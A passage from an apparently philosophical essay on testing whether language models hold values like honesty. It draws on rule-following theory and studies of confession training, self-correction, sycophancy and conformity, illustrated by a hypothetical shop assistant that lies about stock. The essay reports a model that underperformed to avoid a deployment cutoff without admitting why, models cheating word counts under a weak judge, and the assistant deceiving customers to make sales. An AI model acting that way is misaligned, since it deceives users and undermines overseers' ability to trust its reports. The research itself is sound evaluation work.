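OpenAI tested the model on tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour and were unlike those used in training. On average, the chance that it disobeyed an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. This figure depends partly on how often the model disobeyed, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. That share would be about 9 percent if the model disobeyed half the time and 44 percent if it disobeyed a tenth of the time. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

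Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a later version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, its confessions became more likely to report a failure to meet an objective and less likely to express uncertainty. This helps anyone monitoring the model, but it could come from more thorough checking as well as from greater honesty.

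The trained model seemed to do worse on one test, in which it was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit. The shop assistant might likewise admit that a claim about stock was false without saying that it was trying to make a sale.

The main difficulty for the flagging test is that a model can learn to confess as a separate habit, whether or not it treats the deviation as a mistake. Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions because honesty is the easiest way to get the reward. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Showing how one cheated is usually easier than inventing a convincing cover story, so training should favour honest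 confessions.

The habit can come from training and still reflect a value, since many children whose parents praise them for owning up come to care about honesty. But this training deliberately rewards the admission separately from the act, so the model keeps whatever it gained by cheating and earns a further reward for confessing. In an experiment with a weak judge, the model learned to cheat on the word counts, while its confessions became more accurate and eventually covered nearly all of its failures. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. An assistant with this training could confess to all ten lies and lie again the next day, whereas a chess player who thinks a move is against the rules normally has a reason not to make it again.

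A confession also might not reflect a standard the model holds, because the model starts by listing its instructions. If the shop had told the assistant to clear old stock by any means, it might confess to having told a customer that a coat leaks. An assessor who knows about such training should avoid requests that resemble the ones used in it and give less weight to an objection based only on the shop's instructions.

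### Whether a model's self-description is about itself

Barak and colleagues leave open whether a model reports its own conduct more accurately than another model's. If it doesn't, the flagging test might only show how the assistant judges answers in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested whether models know how they behave, using nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately).

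One set of tests measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees. The rate varies by subject, so a model that knew itself should be able to forecast where it gives way more and where less. Blandfort and Pawar collected such forecasts and correlated them with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship. Averaged across models and tests, the results were:

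| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, also shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
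| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The model's forecasts also correlated nearly as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). A separate model that saw the first model's record forecast the first model's behaviour better than the first model did. The larger models were no better at forecasting their own behaviour in particular, although the data couldn't rule out a small improvement.

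In the six sets of tests where a high rate is harmful, models did treat themselves differently, putting their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. If the shop assistant says it would never lie to a customer, the assessor should give this little weight.

These were forecasts of rates across many situations, whereas in the flagging test the assistant judges one answer that is already written. Someone who doesn't know how often he interrupts people may still wince when he hears a recording of himself doing it. Similarly, the assistant could know little about its tendencies and still flag its lies accurately. The suspicion that it would judge its own answer as it would judge anyone's still applies.

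The assessor can check this by showing the assistant the same 110 answers again and attributing them to another shop's assistant. If it flags the same ones, it is applying one standard to itself and the other assistant. Hart would expect this of someone who accepts a rule, since chess players hold everyone who plays to the same standard, including themselves. But Kaplan points out that people outside a legal system can also judge conduct by its rules. Similarly, an assistant that judges all answers alike might be able to say what honesty requires of assistants without being guided by it.

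The assistant might instead flag nine of the ten lies when she says another assistant told them, but only five when she says it told them itself. That would suggest that it excuses itself, as she would expect from the flattering forecasts. But with only ten lies, a gap that large could easily be chance. If the assistant reliably lies about clearance stock, she could get hundreds more lies to test by replaying those conversations, as in Step 3.

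## Step 5. Test whether the model corrects itself, and towards what standard

An assistant can flag a lie and still repeat it, so the proposal also requires the holder of a value to correct itself. Which change counts as a correction depends on the standard. If the shop assistant changes "the last one left" to "twelve in stock", it has moved towards honesty, but for an assistant that follows the refund rule, the opposite change would be the correction. The philosopher Philip Pettit based an account of rule-following on how people correct themselves, and his account helps show what an assessor can learn from watching a model correct itself.

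### Pettit's account

Pettit first published the account in 1990 and has reworked it since. He agrees with Kripke's sceptic that any set of examples fits endlessly many rules. But the examples also affect the person who sees them. After a few sums she is inclined to continue in one way and not others, and Pettit thinks this inclination can single out one rule for her.

Following a rule takes more than an inclination. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food. It will peck at triangular doors of other colours too, so it has picked up a pattern, but it can't think about triangularity or try to get it right. Pettit thinks people can think about patterns because they do things together. For example, someone who wants help finding a certain kind of plant has to have the kind in mind as well as the plant in front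 of her.

This still leaves no room for error. Suppose two people use the invented word "tigroo" for a kind of animal, and each applies it whenever he feels inclined to. Whatever either of them calls a tigroo is then a tigroo by his own rule, so he can't be wrong. The same difficulty came up in Step 3 with Smith, who never carries.

Pettit's solution is that the inclination indicates the rule only in favourable conditions, and that people find out which conditions are favourable by disagreeing. If the two disagree about an animal in the long grass, they conclude that at least one of them has gone wrong, because people who teach and learn from each other assume that they are looking for the same kind of animal. Perhaps one was too far away, or had something wrong with his eyes. The one whom most others contradict will normally give way, since he is more likely to have had the poor view. In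 time they learn which circumstances to distrust and can spot a doubtful judgement without asking others.

People can also disagree with themselves. A man who calls the same animal a tigroo at noon but not at dusk might decide that the dusk misled him. In the later version of the account, Pettit thinks that someone could in principle resolve such disagreements alone, but that this ability is unlikely to develop without other people.

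If the account works, it answers the sceptic where the simple dispositional theory failed. The woman is inclined towards addition rather than quaddition, and her slips don't become part of her rule, because she makes them in conditions she would discount. The account would also explain how a rule can guide her. *Pettit's Wittgenstein* separates the question of how a rule guides someone from the question of what makes a representation right or wrong, which arises even for a simple robot. A person who knows she may be mistaken can try to be right, and Pettit thinks a rule-follower must be able to do that.

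The main objection to Pettit's account, made by Boghossian (2005) in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, is that it is circular. People may trust the wrong conditions, so Pettit has to define the favourable ones as those they would be right to trust, and that depends on what their word means. For example, the shape of a large object is easiest to judge from a distance and its texture from close up, so nobody can say where to stand without knowing whether the word is for shape or texture. Boghossian also objects that Pettit doesn't address the finitude problem.

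Pettit answered his critics in *On Rule-Following, Folk Psychology, and the Economy of Esteem* (2005). In the later genealogy, the factor to blame is whatever best explains the disagreement, given that both people are tracking the same pattern. A sceptic would ask what makes it the same pattern, so I think Boghossian's objection still counts against the account as an explanation of which rule someone follows.

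The same circularity arises in the shop example, as it did with normal conditions in Step 3. The assessor can't say whether clearance stock distorts the assistant's answers until she knows the assistant's rule. But she can observe whether the assistant treats a conflict between its answers as a sign that one of them is faulty, and which one it then gives up.

### Three things called correction

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. Pettit thinks an air-conditioning system controls temperature in much the way a rule-follower controls her judgements. Both keep to a target despite disturbances, and both can fail. But the rule-follower does this consciously and intentionally, or is at least ready to. The shop could add a similar control, a program that compares each answer with the stock list and blocks any mismatch. This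 would stop the lies about stock, but the program would be correcting the assistant as a thermostat corrects a room, and the assistant would have no part in applying the standard.

Retraining can remove a model's errors without the model correcting itself. The developer could fine-tune the assistant on the ten conversations, with true answers in place of the lies. The assistant might never lie about clearance stock again, but the developer would have found the errors and chosen the replacements.

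Revision is different because the model applies the standard. It finds that an answer falls short and changes it for that reason, for instance by telling the customer, "I said this was the last one, but the list shows twelve." Pettit adds that people seldom need to be so deliberate. They mostly follow rules by habit, and they stay in control because an odd result raises a "red flag" that makes them stop and think. For example, someone who bites into what he took for a tomato and finds it spicy will look again and see that it is a pepper. Such standby control requires both noticing that something is wrong and correcting it, and a system might be able to do only one.

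A model may well have learned to revise its answers through retraining. The assessor should distinguish the kinds of correction by who or what applies the standard when an error comes up, not by where the ability came from.

### Errors that models fix only in other people's text

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models rarely improved their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. That result is now dated, because it describes models from before developers began training them to reason at length.

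*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave errors uncorrected because they lack the knowledge to fix them or because they fail to use it. Tsui inserted the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", into either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the same error in its own reply.

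Tsui calculates a model's blind spot by dividing its accuracy after an error in its own reply by its accuracy after the same error in the user's message, then subtracting the result from 1. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5 percent. With that blind spot, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 of them in its own reply. The blind spot was smaller in two Claude models, at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

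Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The word gives no hint of what the mistake is, so the models could already fix many of these errors, but they seldom raised what Pettit calls a red flag over their own text.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets examined, at least half the examples contained no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76 percent.

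Tsui inserted these errors, and the evidence is less clear for mistakes that models make themselves. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known the right answer for the rest. The blind spot therefore explains some of their failures to correct themselves, but perhaps not most.

### Backtracking and giving way

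Reasoning models often go back over their work. When Tsui left an error in the text of several such models, their continuations most often began with a marker such as "Wait". But a model may produce this word only because it appeared thousands of times in the training data, so the assessor should look at what the model does next.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied this by having a user push back. They gave six models a problem that involved updating two counters over many rounds and asked whether the result passed a threshold. They replayed each conversation with one added line, in which the user either questioned the answer or claimed the opposite was true. They also replayed it without the line, because a model may change its answer just from being asked again.

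Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by working the problem out again. Visible calculation appeared in 15 percent of its replies without pushback and in 70 to 91 percent with four of the six polite lines. Of the replies with calculation, 84.6 to 94.1 percent ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, 98 percent of Haiku's replies without visible work switched to it. After adjusting for how often each model gets the problem right, Sonnet was 51.1 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one in response to that line, while Haiku was 16.5 points less likely.

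Neither model had extended reasoning switched on, so Sonnet was recalculating in the reply itself. It could also distinguish correct derivations from flawed ones to some extent. Huang and Zhang replaced its earlier answer with a full derivation that was either correct or contained an error in one round. Depending on how the user challenged it, Sonnet corrected the flawed derivation in 57 or 38 percent of its replies and abandoned the correct one in 6 or 4 percent. However, Sonnet gave up the wrong answer less readily when the flawed derivation accompanied it than when the answer appeared alone.

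Letting a model reason before it answers again seems to help it correct itself. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even a challenge with no information in it can then serve as useful feedback. In question answering, however, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, and that neither challenging them nor asking again repaired the wrong ones. The kind of question may explain part of this difference, because a model can redo a sum but can't reason its way to a date it never learned.

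### Counting repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Someone asks it to reconsider each answer. It repairs 12 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 15 of the 70 right ones:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Asking the model to reconsider lowered its score from 70 to 67. But its revisions were sensitive to the truth, since it changed 40 percent of its wrong answers and only about 21 percent of its right ones. If these were yes-or-no questions and it had changed 27 answers at random, its score would have fallen to about 59.

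Whether the score rises depends on the model's initial accuracy. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers the model corrects and s the share of right answers it makes wrong, the final share of right answers is a + r(1 − a) − sa. Reconsidering therefore helps only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At 70 percent initial accuracy, r must be more than 2.3 times s, but for this model it is only 1.9 times s. With the same r and s but only 50 right answers at first, the model would have ended with about 59.

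For the shop assistant, which tells the truth in 99 percent of the recorded conversations, the required ratio is 99. With the rates in the table, the assistant would retract 4 of its 10 lies and about 212 of its 990 true answers. The shop therefore shouldn't have it reconsider every answer, but the assessor could still learn from the two rates that the assistant treats lies and true answers differently.

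A single count of changed answers would show 27 changes in the first example, but not which of them were improvements. Training a model to stand firm can lower the count by making it ignore good evidence as well as unsupported challenges. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore tests the model's responses to each separately. It challenges right answers without giving the model new information, and it gives the model relevant evidence against wrong ones. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second.

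### From sums to conduct

A model could be very good at correcting its arithmetic and still not correct its lies. Huang and Zhang came closer to testing conduct by giving a model 240 short first-person stories and asking whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. One narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 trial runs, but changed its verdict to "wrong" in a replay where the user was fairly confident that the action was wrong.

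The models responded differently to an opposing opinion and to a mild challenge that stated no opinion. The opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the comparison replays, while the mild challenge added only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to the mild challenge (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1 points). Neither affected Claude Opus 5. These changes can't be classed as corrections or mistakes, because Huang and Zhang didn't assume that any verdict was correct. On average, the effects were nearly 40 points larger for stories on which a model's verdict varied across trial runs than for stories on which it never did. An undecided person might reasonably be swayed by someone else too.

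A model can change its verdict about a narrator without changing its own behavior, so the assessor needs her own test. She can take the conversations in which the assistant lied about clearance stock and add a message after the lie in which the customer says he is going to fetch his card. Nobody has questioned the assistant, but it has one more message in which to correct the lie before he pays. She does the same with 100 of the true answers and counts how often the assistant retracts a lie and how often it retracts a true answer.

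She should also include honest but unprofitable answers, like the warning about a leaky coat in Step 4. An assistant that lets the lie about stock stand but takes back the warning is also correcting itself, but towards sales. Retracting the lie and keeping the warning is better evidence of honesty than an admission to the assessor, because the assistant gives up something the lie would have gained.

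### When the conversation ends

A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so a correction it makes in conversation exists only in the text of that conversation. Each of Huang and Zhang's replays was a separate request, in which the model had only the transcript they sent. If a customer catches the shop assistant in a lie, it may apologise and promise never to lie again, but the next customer will meet an assistant with the same tendencies and no memory of the promise.

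An assistant could have a lasting standard even if none of its corrections persist. A man with severe amnesia could forget every apology and still be honest, if he took back his lies whenever he noticed them. The assessor can test for a similar tendency by replaying a conversation in which the assistant lied. If it retracts the lie in 95 of 100 replays, its tendency to correct itself is stable.

But it also told the lie 100 times. A human shop worker who realised that she kept lying about clearance stock could be on her guard the next time a customer asked. The people in Pettit's account also learn from past disagreements which circumstances to distrust. An assistant without memory can't build up that knowledge.

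The shop could let the assistant write notes that are added to its later prompts. Suppose it writes, "Check the list before saying that an item is the last one", and then does so. The correction has lasted, but the assistant might have obeyed any note. The assessor can test this by replacing the note with one that recommends inventing shortages. If the assistant follows that one just as readily, it was taking its standard from the note.

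Retraining could make the correction permanent, but the developer would then be the one making it. Who makes the correction is less clear if the training examples come from the assistant's own retractions, much as constitutional AI uses a model's criticism of its answers. In that case the assistant has picked out the errors, although the developer still decides to train on the retractions.

An assessor can also set up the kind of disagreement with oneself that Pettit describes. She replays a conversation until the assistant gives conflicting answers, such as that the coat is the last one left and that there are twelve. If the assistant always lies about clearance stock, she can pair one of those lies with a true answer about ordinary stock instead. She then shows it both answers and the relevant stock lists, and asks what it would tell the next customer and why its answers differed. If it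 sees nothing wrong with either answer, that suggests it has no standard for such answers. If it drops the false answer and blames the sales target in its prompt, the assessor can remove the target and see whether the lies stop. If they continue, the assistant has named the wrong cause, as people also do when they wrongly blame the light for a mistaken judgment.

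## Step 6. Test whether the model answers to the assessment of others

An assistant could object to its own lies and take them back without responding to anyone else's objections. The proposal's last condition is answerability, which means being open to assessment by others and responding to it. In Pettit's account, disagreement with other people mainly teaches someone which of their own judgements to distrust. Kripke gives other people a larger part, because he thinks the idea of a rule guiding someone has no real content if we consider that person in isolation.

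### Agreement with a community

Kripke accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about the woman makes her mean addition by "plus". His solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to ask instead when other people may say that she means addition, and what use it is to them to say so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and if her wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they share. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't look like such a slip.

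Saying that someone follows a rule has a practical use. In Kripke's example, a customer gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. She can rely on a grocer who counts as she does, and has reason to avoid one with quus-like habits. Kripke treats such agreement among people as a brute fact that nothing deeper explains.

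The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone on his island since birth. If he feels sure that "green" applies to a blue stone, nothing counts against his judgment, because whatever seems right to him is right. Once he lives among other people, they can tell him he is wrong.

By this standard the shop assistant can fairly be called honest, since it nearly always told the truth. But its ten lies don't look like slips, because they all concern clearance stock. A customer who noticed this would stop relying on what it says about clearance stock, and Kripke's solution allows her to stop crediting it with honesty on that basis. The solution is less useful to someone who wants to know in advance whether a model deserves the credit. The small Llama model in Step 2 would have been credited with addition until someone tried numbers with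 16 digits.

Simon Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite, like a person's. All the people in the world could only ever add finitely many pairs of numbers, so the finitude problem from Step 2 applies to them too. If one person's finite dispositions can't determine what she means, adding her community's dispositions doesn't help.

A community can also agree on a mistake. If "green" applies to whatever other people are inclined to call green, they can't all be wrong about it. Suppose every shop in a trade invents shortages, and everyone there thinks of "the last one left" as sales talk. If their agreement settled what counts as a lie, saying this with more in stock wouldn't be one.

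Boghossian and others argue that Kripke's solution relies on the facts about rule-following that it denies. It gives a condition for crediting someone with addition, and that condition is itself a rule. The sceptic can ask what makes it true that people follow that rule rather than another that gives the same results until next year. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think Kripke was wrong to bring in the community. On their reading of Wittgenstein, a practice requires many occasions of acting but not many people, so someone alone, like Crusoe, could have one.

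### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives other people a different role. On his account, using language consists mainly of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Her listeners work out what follows from it and judge whether she is entitled to it, which depends on her reasons and what else she has said. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, and everyone in a conversation does it to everyone else.

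Suppose a shop worker tells a customer that a coat is the last one left. This commits her to what follows from it, such as that nobody can buy another one tomorrow. She can't also be entitled to say that there are twelve in stock, because the two claims are incompatible. The customer adds the commitment to her score and treats her as entitled to the claim, since shop workers normally know their stock. If he then sees more of the coats on the stock list, he withdraws the entitlement and expects her to explain herself or take the claim back.

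Agreement matters less for Brandom than for Kripke, because Brandom doesn't let the majority decide what is correct. Each scorekeeper distinguishes between what a speaker thinks she is committed to and what she is really committed to, and others can challenge the scorekeeper's judgement. A whole trade could therefore be wrong about invented shortages. The sceptic can still ask what determines the rules for keeping score. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that Brandom is cautious about reducing norms to natural facts, so he doesn't offer the sort of fact the sceptic wants.

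Claudine Verheggen, developing an argument of Donald Davidson's, thinks that no one can have the idea of being mistaken without a second person. Someone who calls an animal a tigroo at noon but not at dusk has reacted in two different ways. To think of one reaction as a mistake, they need the idea that the kind of animal it is doesn't depend on how it strikes them. Verheggen argues that people can have this idea only if they have dealt with someone else who responds to the same things. When their responses differ, the two have to consider what they are both responding to and who is right. They needn't use words in the same way, so the argument doesn't require a community with shared rules.

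Pettit, by contrast, allows that someone could in principle settle such conflicts alone. His supporters can ask why another person's disagreement should give someone the idea of a mistake if a conflict with her own earlier judgement couldn't. A possible answer is that she can drop her earlier judgement when she feels differently, but the other person goes on disagreeing. This argument gives an assessor a reason to look at conversations in which a customer disputes something that both the customer and the assistant can check.

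### Being assessable and taking assessment up

If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, its owner can say that the answer is wrong. So people can assess a calculator, just as they can assess a ruler with its marks in the wrong places. But neither responds to the assessment. To respond, the calculator would have to defend its answer, concede the mistake or change what it does.

A language model can easily sound as if it answers to the assessment of others. If a customer complains that the shop assistant lied, it will probably apologise. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) warn that models may apologise and promise to change without changing what they do, and recommend measuring actions. If harsher penalties improve only the apologies, they aren't affecting anything the model acts as if it cares about.

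In the self-correction test in Step 5, nobody questioned the lie. To test for answerability, the assessor replays the ten conversations up to the lie and then has someone object. She also gives the assistant control of the product page, where a label announces that the coat is the last one. She records what the assistant says and whether it removes the label. She includes true answers as well, because an assistant that gives way to everyone will also concede every lie. Three kinds of assistant should respond differently:

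| Objection | Answers to assessment | Gives way to everyone | Follows the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer cites the stock list after the lie | Concedes and removes the label | Concedes and removes the label | Concedes to him but leaves the label up for other customers |
| A customer doubts a true answer without giving a reason | Gives its evidence and keeps the answer | Takes the answer back | Says whatever is likely to close the sale |
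| The manager complains that a true answer lost a sale | Explains why it told the truth and keeps the answer | Apologises and changes the answer | Changes to an answer that sells |

The manager's complaint matters because answering to others doesn't always mean agreeing with them. Someone who values honesty can take a complaint seriously and still reject it, as the driver on her way to the hospital does when her passenger tells her to slow down.

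Suppose the assistant apologises in 95 of 100 replays in which the customer cites the stock list, but removes the label in only 20. It may not have known that it could remove the label. The assessor can check by having a manager ask it to. If it does so in 98 of 100 replays, lack of ability doesn't explain why it usually left the label in place for the customer, and the apologies are weak evidence that it has accepted the complaint.

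Brandom's account suggests also checking whether the assistant withdraws advice that rested on a claim it has given up. If it told the customer to order today because the coat was the last one, and then concedes that there are twelve, it should withdraw the advice too. The assessor can also have the customer contradict himself, for example by saying that he has never used the shop and later that he bought a scarf there in May. An assistant that keeps score of commitments should notice the conflict if it matters to the order.

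### In the game or only supplying the moves

According to *Asymmetric Communication*, no result of such a test could show that the assistant answers to anyone. The paper describes conversations between people and models as asymmetric in three ways: only the people enforce standards of correctness, only they have commitments and can be held to account, and what the model writes has standing only if people take it up. On this view, a model prompts scorekeeping in its readers but does none itself. The customer can rightly call the assistant's claim false, but it isn't the assistant's mistake, because the assistant never undertook a commitment.

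The paper calls its criterion positional. Something can undertake a commitment only if it has a place in a practice where others can challenge and penalise it, and where it bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. The paper says the criterion is deliberately one that behaviour can't satisfy. Making a model more capable doesn't change its position, though it makes people more likely to forget this.

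The view explains why a customer with a complaint should expect redress from the shop. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the assessor's results. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a place in such a practice. An institution considering this would surely want to know how the system responds to challenges. People similarly give children more responsibility as they show they can respond to criticism.

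*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that if a chatbot's output is meant to emulate speech acts, people can't avoid describing the chatbot in terms that ascribe commitments and entitlements to it. If the assistant tells a customer "I'll hold the coat until Friday", the customer will say that it promised. The paper argues that this creates a gap in responsibility, whereas *Asymmetric Communication* holds that the people who deployed the system remain responsible. The customer's choice of words isn't enough to establish either position, since people also say that a satnav promised them a clear road.

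The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a middle view in an essay on critics who call the output of language models meaningless. He says models are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it". Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* summarises his reasons. Most people have no direct contact with black holes but can talk about them meaningfully because they rely on experts, and a model might get some of its content from human language in the same way. Wolfendale agrees that models don't intend to communicate, but compares what they write to rumours. A rumour can come from many people and express nobody's intention, but people can still interpret it, question it and trace where it came from.

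In Belshaw's summary, people differ from current models because others can ask them for reasons and reshape their views. Some models now do part of this, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it recalculated after being challenged (see Step 5), although such changes last only as long as the conversation. The comparison with rumours also fits the ten lies poorly. The assistant had the stock list and was answering the customer's direct question, and he could ask it to explain its answer, which he could not do with a rumour.

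### What makes a pattern a norm

Anagnou and Salge approach the matter from the side of the group. They want a definition of a norm that could apply to people, animals and software without assuming that the members think alike or understand one another. Building on work by Evan Westra and colleagues on animals, Anagnou and Salge define a norm by three features:

- The members of a group behave in a regular way.
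- The group maintains the regularity socially. This requires that members can influence each other, that each has a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, and that others can affect that stake by reward or punishment.
- The regularity is one of several that could have become established, so that similar groups in similar conditions can settle on different ones.

If all the animals in a dry region drink at the same waterhole, their behaviour is regular, but the landscape explains it and nobody maintains it. The third feature excludes cases such as the race between high-speed trading firms. Each firm's speed costs its rivals money, so the firms keep each other fast, but every such market ends up as fast as technology allows. Driving on the left is different, since driving on the right would have worked equally well.

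Each feature has a test, and the tests can be run on any group whose conditions an experimenter can control:

1. Check whether variation in the behaviour shrinks across the group. If it doesn't, there is no regularity to explain.
2. Remove the means by which members affect each other's stakes. If the regularity disappears, the group was maintaining it. If it persists, ask whether the same group maintained it earlier, as happens when people internalise a norm.
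3. Run the group many times from similar starting points. If it always settles on the same behaviour, the regularity isn't a norm.

These are tests for norms, and an assessor can't use them directly as tests for values. Suppose the members of a group stop telling the truth as soon as nobody can punish them for lying. The group's honesty shows clear signs of being socially maintained, but most people would doubt that its members value honesty. They are like the shopkeeper who tells the truth because a colleague is listening. Someone who acts on criticism because she sees that it is right would keep doing so even when she could ignore it without consequence.

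The third test also gives an odd result for honesty. If every group that depends on shared information ended up punishing lies, general honesty wouldn't count as a norm, although local exceptions for flattery or surprise parties might. The tests are more useful for finding out what keeps a pattern in place, as Anagnou and Salge do with two published experiments.

### Copying a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer if everyone else in the room had just given it. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues adapted his experiment for language models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it the same wrong answer from several invented participants and asked it to answer last. In many cases the model switched to the majority's answer. It switched more often when the majority was larger or when the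 model was less certain of its own answer.

Anagnou and Salge accept that this behaviour is regular, since the model moves towards the group. This is a generous reading, because the group consists of one model and some lines of text. For the same reason, they conclude that the behaviour isn't a norm. The invented participants can't respond to the model, and no other agent can affect anything the model acts as if it cares about.

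Anagnou and Salge think the model may have a kind of stake, which they call an emulated stake. People in Asch's experiment could worry about looking foolish. A model has no such history, but it learned from an enormous amount of text by and about people who do worry about this, so it may act as though agreement mattered. Zhu's prompt didn't tell the model to agree with anyone, so Anagnou and Salge trace the tendency to training. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced the tendency, sharply in two model families and slightly in two others that had conformed little to begin with, which suggests that it came from the first stage of training, on text.

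A simpler explanation is that reading the same answer several times makes a model more likely to give it. The model could also be treating the others' answers as evidence, as a sensible person might. Zhu's experiment can't rule out either explanation. Bito and colleagues came closer in 2026 by having models vote in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after simulated colleagues had argued for the other option. The models conformed more when these colleagues supposedly had extra information, which fits a search for the best answer. But five of the six models also conformed more when their reputation could suffer, for instance because the ballot carried their names or the vote would count in a performance review. Neither repetition nor evidence explains this effect of reputation well.

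Anagnou and Salge call the conformity of these models an emulated regularity. People maintained the pattern by approving of those who agreed and disapproving of those who didn't. The model reproduces the pattern, but the agents now showing it have never maintained it among themselves. A child who picks up a custom after people have stopped enforcing it differs from these agents because she belongs to the community that once enforced it and could still correct her.

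The shop assistant's honesty could also be an emulated regularity. People generally punish lying, and their writing reflects this, so a model trained on that writing may mostly tell the truth even if no one around it has enforced the habit. Such honesty might still be reliable, but it would have the same exceptions as the writing. For example, the model might falsely claim that an item is the last one in stock, as product pages commonly do.

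Anagnou and Salge suggest putting such models in a group where the other members really can reward or punish disagreement. An experimenter could then see whether the inherited tendency turns into a norm and whether different groups develop different norms. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would show what each stage of training contributed.

### Agreeing on a name

In the second experiment, the models actually interacted with each other. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues created populations of 24 agents, each run by a language model. In every round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds. It was instructed to collect as many points as possible, but wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

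Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points per round on average. An agent breaks even when it matches a third of the time, and it gains 100 points every round once everyone uses the same name. The populations reliably settled on one name without central coordination.

The shared name is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, because the agents' choices converge, each agent can make another lose points by failing to match, and different runs settle on different names. Anagnou and Salge describe the last feature as weak, because the populations had a strong bias towards particular names. This bias arose only when the agents interacted.

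A 2026 follow-up by Flint and colleagues shows that population size can change whether a convention counts as a norm. They used pairs of words and the same points as before. In large populations, they replaced the models with simulated agents that chose words with the probabilities measured in each model. In a small population, either word could become the convention. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the convention fails the third test and is no longer a norm, although each agent still works the same way.

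*Asymmetric Communication* denies that conventions like these are norms, because their standing depends on people who later oversee and evaluate them. Part of this disagreement is about the word "norm". Anagnou and Salge deliberately make no claim about what happens in an agent's mind, so a group can pass all three of their tests even if none of its members treats a deviation as a mistake. An agent that picks an unpopular name loses 50 points and chooses differently in later rounds. It may only be learning which names earn points, and the experiment gives no evidence of the normative attitude that Step 4 tested for.

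The experimenters also supplied the stake by telling the agents to collect points. The result shows that models can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but, as Anagnou and Salge point out, it doesn't show what models would maintain among themselves without such instructions. A shop that gave several assistants a shared sales target would also be supplying a stake. If the assistants all began inventing shortages, the target would be the first thing to investigate.

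### Whether fine-tuning is social maintenance

Developers reward some of a model's answers and not others, much as parents praise a child for telling the truth. If this counts as social maintenance, a fine-tuned model's honesty would be more than a copy of a human pattern.

In the usual method of fine-tuning, people say which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa treat negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and conclude that people and the model together establish what counts as correct. They extend this interpretation to training in which models rate each other's answers and no person takes part.

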